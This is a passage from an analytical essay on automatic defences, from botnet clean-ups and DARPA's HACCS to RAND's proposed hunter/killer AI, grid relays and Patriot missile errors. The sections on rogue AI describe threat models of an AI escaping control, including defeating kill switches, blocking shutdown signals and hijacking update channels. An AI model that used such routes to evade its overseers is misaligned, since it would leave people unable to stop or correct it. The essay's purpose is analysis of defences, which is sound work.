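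But an owner may know something the FBI doesn't. A company's security team might have left a web shell in place for a few days to watch the intruder, and the FBI's command would end the investigation. Secrecy makes this worse. According to The Record, the Justice Department could delay public disclosure of the PlugX operation until January, so someone whose computer the FBI cleaned in August may not have heard about it for months.

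Late notice also weakens the evidence that the clean-up was safe. By the rule used earlier for IRON, 4,258 clean-ups without damage would mean that the risk for each machine was very probably below 0.07%. But owners who don't know that the FBI has changed something on their computer will not blame the FBI when it stops working. Prompt notice, with a number to call, would be fairer to owners and give the next judge better evidence.

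The intruders may also resist. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Hackers* describes how the US government disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices in 2024. According to the department, the network's Chinese operators tried to stop the operation by attacking the servers the FBI was using, but failed. A clean-up that depends on one command from one place can fail if the opponent blocks it, which is one reason to want software that can act by itself.

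### DARPA's HACCS programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to build defensive software that spreads by itself in 2017. Its programme, Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), targeted botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one controller. DARPA considered ordinary clean-up too slow for large botnets, and existing methods of acting on other people's machines too imprecise, since the repair might have side effects.

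HACCS had three main parts. Researchers would first identify the networks that contained hijacked devices and work out what software ran there. They would then produce reliable ways to break in through known flaws. Finally, autonomous agents would enter and move through these networks, find the malware and disable it, with as little effect as possible on everything else.

This is much closer to Welchia than the FBI's operations are, because the agents would exploit flaws themselves and choose where to go next. The main difference from Welchia is the limit on side effects, which is hard to prove. By the same rule, an agent that cleaned 3,000 test devices without breaking any could still break up to 200 devices in a botnet of 200,000. Most would be home routers, but a few might connect a clinic or a pumping station, and the agent may not be able to tell which.

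DARPA awarded contracts, and researchers made progress on parts of the problem, such as mapping botnets and analysing malware. But there seems to be no public account of HACCS agents cleaning up a live botnet, or of anyone measuring how often they cause side effects outside the laboratory. Although the programme may have produced tools that remain secret, it has not publicly shown that an autonomous agent can keep its side effects within a known limit on machines whose owners did not consent to it.

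### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

The idea of a defence that spreads has returned in discussions of AI that escapes human control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research institute RAND, considers what the United States could do quickly and alone if such an AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer examines three options: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and two kinds of specialised AI tools.

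| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs | Find the rogue AI and remove it |
| Access | Break into machines and stay there | The same |
| Ability | Change their own code fast enough to keep competing | Disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts |
| Control | Ideally a kill switch | Remain under human control, or reliably share human aims |

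Vermeer assumes that defenders could meet the requirement for access, because the rogue AI would presumably have the same hacking skills already. That does not follow if the AI closes the flaws it used to get in, and Vermeer acknowledges in a footnote that his argument assumes it has not. Weaver and Ellis noted that attackers in 2006 already routinely closed the flaw they had used, and sometimes others, to keep rivals out.

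Digital vermin have another problem, which Vermeer does not discuss. They would run useless calculations on every machine the rogue AI might use, which would also take computing power from the machines' owners. A hospital server slowed down enough to be useless to the AI would also be too slow for the doctors. Vermin that could distinguish the AI's programs from the hospital's could spare the hospital, but they could then end the AI's programs directly, which is what the hunter/killer is designed to do.

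### The kill switch as a weakness

Vermeer thinks a kill switch in digital vermin might be optional, because recovery could come second to stopping the AI, and because the AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. The risk of the AI using the switch depends on its design. A switch triggered by a secret password is weak, because the AI can find the password by taking apart a captured copy. If the vermin stop only on a message signed with a key that defenders keep offline, the AI can learn from a copy how to check the signature but not how to forge it. Requiring a quorum of keys, as described for software updates, would also make key theft harder.

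The AI could still block the message. The designers could instead make each copy stop unless it receives a signed renewal every hour, which would end a runaway outbreak even if nobody could reach the copies. But then the AI would only have to cut off their communications for an hour to stop them.

The vermin's ability to change their own code is a worse threat to the switch. Suppose there are 10 million copies and one in a million has lost its switch through a change to its code. When defenders press the switch, ten copies survive. If these double every 50 seconds, as the worms in the simulation did at first, they are back to 10 million in about 17 minutes, and none of the new copies has a switch. Evolution would remove any part that stops a program from surviving. The designers would have to make the switch impossible to change, but then the rogue AI would know which part of the program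 always stays the same.

### Whether effectiveness excludes control

Vermeer worries that hunter/killer AI may not be able to be both effective and under human control. A rogue AI acts without permission, at its own speed and by any means it can find. A hunter that has to wait for approval, or may use only certain methods, might lose to it, but a hunter with as much independence as its opponent might become another rogue AI. Other AI systems could monitor and restrain the hunter, but that might also make it too weak.

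Vermeer also suggests that the hunter may have an advantage, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from hacked devices. If more computing power makes an AI more capable, the defenders could place some restrictions on theirs without losing that advantage.

Restrictions probably do make a hunter less effective when it must pursue an adaptive opponent through strangers' machines, but some matter much less than others. Limiting the hunter to machines whose owners have agreed hardly slows it down on those machines, whereas requiring a person to approve every step might. Its designers should therefore limit where it can go and which commands it can give before they limit how fast it can act.

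Someone also has to decide when to release the tools. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. If officials wrongly blamed China and sent a defensive program into Chinese networks, it could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

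Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than the pulses or the shutdown. He concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before such a crisis starts, and that preventing one is paramount because there are no reliable countermeasures.

### What installing the tools beforehand would change

Vermeer considers tools that governments would release after a rogue AI had appeared. Installing them earlier would largely remove some of the difficulties. Owners could consent, and developers could test the tools on ordinary machines for years. The tools would not need to break in, so a rogue AI could not keep them out just by closing a security flaw.

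The defenders would also get a head start. In the simulated race, each side's share of the machines was roughly proportional to its number of copies at the start. A friendly worm that starts on one machine against an opponent on 30 gets about 3%. If it started on 3,000, it would get 3,000/3,030, or 99%. But a defence that is already on most machines hardly needs to spread to the rest, which removes much of the reason for building a worm.

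Installing the tool in advance also creates new dangers. A rogue AI could study it for years, practise against its own copy and prepare a way around it. Worse, it could take over the update channel, as the SolarWinds attackers did, and control every installed copy at once. It could then use those copies to remove the other defences, since a tool able to remove a powerful AI from a network would be well suited to that.

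The tool would also make mistakes in years when there was no rogue AI to fight. Suppose it runs on 10 million machines and wrongly deletes an important program on each one once every 10,000 years, on average. That would be 1,000 wrong deletions a year, with no benefit to offset them. A tool kept switched off until a crisis would avoid these mistakes, but nobody would know how well it would work once it was switched on.

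A reasonable compromise is to give each machine a small resident program that acts on defenders' commands, instead of installing one that hunts for threats by itself. The resident program could look for a threat that defenders had described and carry out a few narrow commands, such as ending a particular process. Defenders would write and test the command once they had identified the threat, sign it with several keys and send it in stages. This would work much like the PlugX clean-up, except that the owner would have agreed beforehand, and it could use resident national agents like those planned for Cyber Shield. However, a command that takes a day to test would be useless against an AI that changes every few minutes, so the resident program would also need some general authority to isolate a machine.

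### Drexler's active shields

Long before anyone proposed a defence against rogue AI that would already be in place everywhere, the engineer Eric Drexler considered one against dangerous nanomachines, devices built atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he wrote that some nanomachines might copy themselves from ordinary materials, and that if a few escaped or were released on purpose, they could multiply and consume living things. He proposed "active shields", systems of defensive nanomachines that would search for dangerous ones and destroy them, much as white blood cells attack bacteria.

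Drexler saw that this was harder than ordinary engineering, because a shield has to withstand whatever an intelligent opponent can design, not just hazards like weather and careless drivers. He suggested that developers run both sides of an arms race inside the laboratory, with one team inventing attackers and the other improving the shield. The NCSC's plan for red and blue agents uses the same basic idea.

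Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known objection in *Wired* in 2000. He argued that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the living world. This would be a false positive, but the machines acting on it could reproduce, and there would be nowhere outside the shield from which to repair it. Joy also thought that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He proposed giving up some kinds of research instead.

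Joy's "nothing could prevent" is too strong, since a shield doesn't have to copy itself. Factories could make the defensive machines, and each could stop working after a few days unless it received a signal. Such a shield would be slower and more expensive to maintain, but a mistake would be limited to the machines the factories had made. Drexler's proposal and Joy's objection both look much less extreme if defence is separated from reproduction.

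It is also unclear whether a shield would have to be everywhere in advance. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast self-copying machines could consume the living world without being detected. Machines that multiply quickly produce a lot of heat, which satellites could detect. Those slow enough to stay near the limit of detection would need about 20 months to do so. If that is right, a worldwide network of sensors, which could not consume living things themselves, plus a response prepared in advance might be enough.

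The simulation shows that computer worms allow far less time than 20 months, so the argument for installing something beforehand is stronger on networks. In both cases, however, the main thing needed beforehand is the ability to detect the threat and respond on the spot, and neither detection nor a local response requires anything that reproduces.

### Whether lawful defenders are at a disadvantage

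Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that defenders who obey the law may lose to an AI that does not. In their view, a hostile AI can spread to every server it hacks, pay people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping it. A defensive AI cannot do any of this because the people or companies it acts for are liable for what it does. A security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' servers, and a police AI has to wait for a crime and stop at the border. An army's AI could go further, but other countries might treat that as an act of war.

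They also argue that if winning in one field is enough for a takeover, and the attacker can win there, defences in the other fields do not matter. This is true almost by definition, although they call it a theorem. They admit that they do not know whether any one field is enough, which is the hard question. They also list the advantages of acting legally, such as public trust, money, staff and help from the authorities.

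The law badly handicaps digital vermin and hunter/killer AI, because both work by breaking into other people's machines, but it hardly affects a defence that the machine's owner has installed. An installed defence already has permission to read the machine's memory and end its programs, whereas an intruder first has to get that permission by some trick. Being free to break into a million machines helps an attacker much less if most of them already have a defender.

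Resident defences also help unprotected machines. In the simulation, a worm that starts from one machine infects half of the 300,000 vulnerable ones in about 15 minutes. If nine out of ten were immune beforehand, a worm searching at random would find victims only a tenth as often and would need about two hours to infect half of the remaining 30,000. That might give their owners time to disconnect them. A capable AI would search more cleverly, so the delay would be shorter in practice.

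Another advantage of defending a machine from within is that the defender does not need to know who is attacking. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that being able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also protect people against one that obeyed a criminal, a hostile state or a company seeking power. The officials in RAND's exercise could not agree on a response until they knew whom to blame, but a water company can block an intruder without knowing who is responsible.

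The disadvantage remains for machines that nobody defends. Home routers and cameras rarely run security software, and their owners seldom know when someone has hijacked the devices. A rogue AI could also rent servers in a country that refuses to cooperate. Court-authorised clean-ups can deal with some of these machines, but the PlugX operation needed months and nine warrants to clean about 4,000 of them. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary protections such as firewalls may not be enough against an AI that already controls a lot of resources.

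Governments could reduce the problem without building a program that spreads itself. They could require manufacturers to give routers and cameras an update channel that works by default, and agree in advance with other countries on how to get a warrant within hours. Having a judge on call at night would help more against a fast attack than a defensive worm would, and the worm would be harder to withdraw afterwards.

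## Protective relays on electric grids

For about a century, electricity companies have installed defences that act automatically. A protective relay measures the current and voltage at one point on a grid. If the readings look like those of a short circuit, the relay opens a circuit breaker, a large switch that disconnects the line, transformer or generator. This can take less than a tenth of a second. No one approves it first, because a short circuit can destroy a transformer before an operator has read the alarm, and a replacement may take more than a year to arrive.

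The equipment's owner normally installs the relay and chooses its settings. Relays nearly always work well, but in August 2003 and April 2025 they helped turn local problems into blackouts that each affected about 50 million people.

### How a distance relay recognises a fault

The distance relay, a common type on long lines, divides voltage by current to get the impedance, measured in ohms. Normally the current flows through customers' equipment and the impedance is high. If a tree touches the line, current flows through the tree to the ground, and the relay measures little more than the impedance of the wire between itself and the tree. Each kilometre of wire adds about the same impedance, so the measurement also shows how far away the fault is.

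Take a 345-kilovolt line, a common size in the United States. The voltage between each of its wires and the ground is 199 kilovolts. When the line carries 1,000 amperes, the relay calculates

199,000 / 1,000 = 199 ohms

If the wire has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, a short circuit 50 kilometres away gives only about 20 ohms, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

Relays also provide backup for one another. Suppose the line is 80 kilometres long and leads to a second line of the same length. Engineers might give the relay three zones:

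| Zone | Trips below | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 ohms | Most of its own line | None |
| 2 | 38 ohms | All of its own line and the start of the next | A fraction of a second |
| 3 | 70 ohms | Both lines, with a small margin | 1 to 2 seconds |

Zone 3 is for a short circuit on the second line that the equipment there has failed to clear. But suppose that other lines have failed and this one has to carry their power. The current rises to 2,500 amperes and the voltage drops to 85% of normal:

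0.85 × 199,000 / 2,500 ≈ 68 ohms

This is below 70, so after a second or two the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. The line is overloaded but could have carried the extra current for a while.

Real relays also measure the angle between voltage and current. In a short circuit the current lags far behind the voltage, while under ordinary load they rise and fall almost together. The angle usually helps to distinguish a short circuit from load, but the current also lags more on a badly overloaded grid.

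### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The trouble began that afternoon in northern Ohio, when lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy touched untrimmed trees. Relays correctly disconnected the lines, and the power moved to those that remained. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected the 345-kilovolt line from Sammis to Star, although the line had no short circuit. The flow was above the line's emergency rating, the voltage was low, and reactive power was almost ten times as high as earlier in the day, so the relay's measurements resembled those of a distant fault. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the investigation by the North American reliability organisation NERC, calls the loss of this line a seminal event, after which failures began to spread beyond northeastern Ohio.

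| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Zone 3 relay disconnects Sammis–Star |
| 16:08:59 | A line in central Ohio trips after a short circuit and a zone 3 operation |
| 16:09:06 | Zone 3 relay disconnects a line in northwestern Ohio, with voltage at 80% |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:39 | Lines trip across Michigan, and northern Ohio loses its last large line to Pennsylvania |
| Immediately afterwards | The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumps to 3,700 megawatts |
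| By 16:13 | Much of the northeastern United States and Ontario has no power |

Within five minutes of the loss of the Sammis–Star line, zone 3 relays disconnected another 13 important lines. Some relays in Michigan were worse, because their owners had given zone 2 the reach of zone 3 without its delay. All of these relays worked as set.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. The task force concluded that the zone 2 and 3 relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into an object below. One line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes that day at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. In that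 time, operators could have cut off some customers in Ohio to keep power on for the rest.

It is less certain whether they would have done so. FirstEnergy's operators had already missed an hour of line failures, partly because their alarm software had stopped working. Automatic equipment for cutting off customers when the voltage fell would have been a better safeguard, but northeastern Ohio had none.

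Relays also limited the damage. Once the northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, the areas to the south and west kept their power. The power stations that shut down avoided serious damage, so companies could restart them within days. Without relays, equipment that takes months to replace would have burned out.

### How correct actions add up to a blackout

Suppose ten identical lines share a flow of 1,000 megawatts, or 100 each, and each line's relay trips above 115 megawatts. If one line fails, the other nine carry about 111 each and stay in service. If two fail, the remaining eight must carry 125 each, so all their relays trip and the whole 1,000 megawatts is lost.

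Each of the eight relays responds correctly to an overload on its own line, so inspecting them one by one would reveal nothing wrong. But their settings don't account for where the power will go once a line disconnects, so each disconnection helps cause the next, unlike in a common-mode failure.

The example also shows that a grid can seem safe for years because it survives the loss of any single line, even though losing a second would bring down the whole grid.

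### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In Spain and Portugal the voltage was too high, whereas in Ohio it had been too low. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the first of its kind. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts led by two people from grid operators that the blackout had not affected, though staff from the Spanish operator and regulator also took part.

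The cascade depended on reactive power, the part of an electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the local voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts shortly after 12:32, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power (Albustami and Taha, 2025, *The Iberian Blackout*), and the voltage rose.

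At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada. The plants connected through it had been supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. Without them the voltage rose further, and more relays tripped. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the next disconnections removed 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts in five provinces a second later. Spain lost about 2,000 megawatts in these three groups of disconnections, which took about 20 seconds. By 12:33:24 the Iberian Peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe.

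When the first relay tripped, the main 400-kilovolt grid near Granada stood at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit of 420. But the relay responded to the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side. According to the American research institute EPRI, fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side had pushed that voltage too high. Operators watching the main grid therefore could not see how close the plants were to disconnecting.

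The panel found that many relay settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. These disconnections were wrong even when judged only by local conditions.

The rules also left hardly any margin. Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A plant could therefore obey the rules and still disconnect only 0 to 5 kilovolts above the grid's limit. In Portugal, where that limit was 420, the same plants would have had a margin of 15 to 20 kilovolts.

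Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power. But operators had to connect them by hand, while the relays could disconnect plants instantly. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to add the rest. The panel recommends automating the reactors, and its simulations suggest that more reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

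Another automatic defence worked as designed but did not help. When a grid runs short of power, it disconnects some customers to restore the balance. It did so on 28 April, but those customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, and Albustami and Taha count its disconnection among the things that raised the voltage in the last minute.

A single disconnection is easy to reverse. After a short circuit, the breaker often closes again by itself in under a second. Restarting a whole country's grid is much harder. Power Magazine reports that attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several Spanish regions, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some parts of Spain had no electricity for 16 hours.

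### Who answers for the Iberian blackout

The panel assigned no blame, and the companies involved have disagreed about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, asked for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect" disconnections, which suggests that the plants were at fault. The Spanish government's report, summarised by the trade outlet Enlit, ruled out a cyberattack and cited insufficient voltage control and apparently improper disconnections as causes.

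In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, opened nearly 100 cases against companies in the sector. It warned that the cases do not in themselves attribute the cause of the 2025 blackout to these companies (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*). Red Eléctrica faces a fine of up to €60 million, according to Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026).

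El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by 3 December the regulator had calculated the first proposed fines, all for minor infringements. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) puts the maximum for such fines at €600,000. The oil company Repsol alone has said it would claim €175 million in damages. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

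Fines are hard to set fairly when many small causes combine. In the example of the ten lines, either of the first two failures would have been harmless alone, so each owner could blame the other. A wrong setting is easier to penalise if an inspector finds it before it contributes to a failure.

### The rules that followed 2003

NERC's standards for the North American grid were voluntary before the 2003 blackout. The task force on the blackout asked for mandatory and enforceable standards with government oversight, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Congress passed a law requiring such standards in 2005, and the first ones became binding in the United States in 2007. Federal regulators approve them, and NERC and its regional bodies enforce them.

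One standard deals directly with the mistake at Sammis–Star. Its main test is that a relay on a large line must not trip at 150% of the line's rated current when the voltage is 85% of normal. For a line rated at 2,000 amperes, the limit is

0.85 × 199,000 / 3,000 ≈ 56 ohms

A relay that tripped on heavy load at 70 ohms would break this rule. But a limit of 56 ohms at every angle would weaken the backup, because the second line in the example ends 64 ohms away. Engineers can often solve this by making the relay's reach depend on the angle between voltage and current, so that it still reaches 70 ohms when the current lags as it does in a short circuit, but not when the angle is typical of load.

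Other standards require owners to coordinate their settings. If a short circuit occurs on one company's line, that company's relay should act first and its neighbour's only if the first fails. This works only if each company knows the other's settings and delays. Owners must also check whether each relay operation was correct and, if it was not, find and fix the cause. The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the limit has risen with inflation.

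Spain had rules about settings too, but many plants did not follow them. In its voluntary recommendations, the European panel asks grid operators to check the settings and to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, when a wrong setting does little harm. It also asks regulators to monitor whether their rules work.

### How often relays act wrongly

NERC calls a wrong operation a misoperation. The misoperation rate is the percentage of all operations that are misoperations, according to the *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. In the western region, 53 of 1,223 operations (4.3%) were misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. In one mid-continent region, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations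 Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

These rates are much better than those of the detector described at the beginning, 91% of whose alarms were false. Relays have an easier task because a nearby short circuit looks very different from ordinary load, whereas a login with a stolen password looks much like a legitimate one.

But a low average error rate is a poor guide to the risk of cascades, because relays are most likely to act wrongly when the grid is already under strain. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026) cites NERC's count of 60 significant events on the transmission grid in 2024, of which 34, or 57%, involved misoperations, compared with 46 out of 70 in 2023. These shares are high partly because a misoperation can turn a routine fault into an event that companies have to report. Even so, misoperations can clearly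 play a large part in serious events when the average error rate is only about 5%.

Most of the errors are also the kind that spreads. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common type of misoperation, and the laboratory identified incorrect settings as the leading cause of unnecessary trips on lines. Engineers can correct a setting once they know about it. NERC (2026) planned to publish the first of a series of annual analyses for protection engineers by the end of 2026. These would look closely at individual events, which should be more useful to engineers than another percentage.

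### What carries over to AI defences

The ten lines could equally be ten servers that share a hospital's appointment requests. Suppose an AI defence isolates any server whose traffic suddenly rises by more than 15%, because such a rise often signals an attack. If it isolates two servers, the other eight each receive 25% more traffic, so it isolates them too. Each decision may have been reasonable given that server's traffic, but the defence itself caused the last eight alarms.

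To prevent this, the defence needs information about what its other copies have just done. The hourly cap suggested for the Army's IRON would also help. Such a cap would be dangerous for relays, because they must disconnect a line with a real short circuit however many other lines are already disconnected. But a hacked server seldom does irreparable damage within seconds, so an AI defence can usually pause and wait for a human decision.

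The Iberian blackout also shows the risk of automating only half of a response. If software isolates servers in a second but people need an hour to bring spare ones into service, the software will remove servers faster than people can replace them. Organisations should automate harmless remedies, such as adding capacity, before they automate isolation.

Relays are much easier to test than AI models, however. An engineer can feed a relay a voltage and a current that correspond to 68 ohms, see whether it trips, and expect the same result next year. A relay has only a few inputs, so the engineer can test the whole range. An AI model may respond to thousands of details, and its next update may change how it responds.

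Even so, testing each relay would not have prevented the blackout of 2003, because somebody also had to study how the relays would act together. Albustami and Taha have developed a method that calculates how one disconnection would change the voltage at every other relay and which relay would trip next. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 connection points, it identified every event that led to a further disconnection within the time in which relays act. The method still has to be proven on a real grid, where settings may be missing or wrong. Relays at least have settings to look up, whereas an operator would have to estimate the equivalent for an AI defence by experiment.

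Relay settings can also become unsuitable simply because the grid around them changes. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC found that the North American grid performed reliably in 2025 but that new risks were reducing the margin for error. Computer networks change faster than grids, so the thresholds for AI defences will need review more often than relay settings do.

The most important difference is that relays mostly respond to accidents, such as falling trees, while an AI defence also faces attackers who can choose when and how to trigger it. Somebody who knew the threshold in the hospital example could send enough traffic to two servers to make the defence shut down the other eight. Relays face some of this danger too, since many are now small computers. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) reported that cyber and physical attacks on the grid were increasing,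 and malware used against Ukraine's grid in 2016 included a tool for disabling one manufacturer's relays. But the misoperation rates above come almost entirely from accidents and mistakes, so an AI defence with an equally good record in quiet years could still fail badly against an opponent who had studied it.

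## Patriot missile batteries in 2003

A relay opens a breaker without human approval, but the crew of a Patriot missile battery can stop it from firing. Patriot is an American air defence system that entered service in the 1980s. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, although people had the authority to prevent both mistakes.

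### How a battery decides what to shoot at

A battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF). In this system, the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code.

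John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The semi-automatic mode will not fire until an operator authorises it, while the automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight. If the crew hesitates, the semi-automatic mode may let an enemy missile through, and the automatic mode may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

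The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for step-by-step human control. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war too confident in the automatic mode.

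### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and got none. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The crew broke no rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and blamed the Tornado's IFF, according to the Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry agreed that the IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, but it also listed several other causes.

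The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models used worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have disabled this IFF too, but without the codes the crew lost a possible check.

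A missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an object was hostile. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so if the IFF failed on only 1% of them, about 410 friendly flights gave no reply. Even if Iraq had fired ten anti-radiation missiles, about 98% of the objects that gave no reply would have been friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" and had done so in many training exercises.

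The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

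### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, some commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a Patriot missile nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how this happened. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries each mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their reports made the batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

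In Hawley's account, radar interference had made the software track a missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

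The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but both may be right in what they say about confidence. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If two batteries each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of showing a false track, both would show one in only one case in a million. But if the radars were interfering with each other, the second report added almost no evidence that a missile was real. An AI defence that waits for a second sensor to confirm the first has the same problem if both sensors share a fault.

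Accounts of the consequences differ too. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Why the power to refuse was not enough

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units (18%) were mistakes. (*Machine Failing* gives 25% because it includes an incident in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.) But there were 41,000 sorties, so only about one in 20,000 led to a mistaken engagement. The share of engagements that were mistakes was high because there were so few real targets. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, and says that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks rather than airspace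 filled mostly with friendly aircraft.

The people involved could refuse to fire, but they lacked most of what they needed to do so sensibly:

| What a person needs | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About one minute | The second report came seconds after the first |
| Independent evidence | No direct link to headquarters | Two reports that may have shared one fault |
| Practice in spotting false alarms | Very little | Very little |
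| Controls that do what they expect | Yes | No, on Hawley's account |

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. US law had long required a human decision in some missile defences, but he says nobody clearly defined "positive human control" and that in practice it meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station. General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

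Experts disagree about how much difference better crews would have made. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. *Machine Failing* argues that experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had little time or information. It places more of the blame on how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. The Army and Raytheon did not get feedback from soldiers until it was too late to change the design. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the flaw remained and crews did not learn about it in training.

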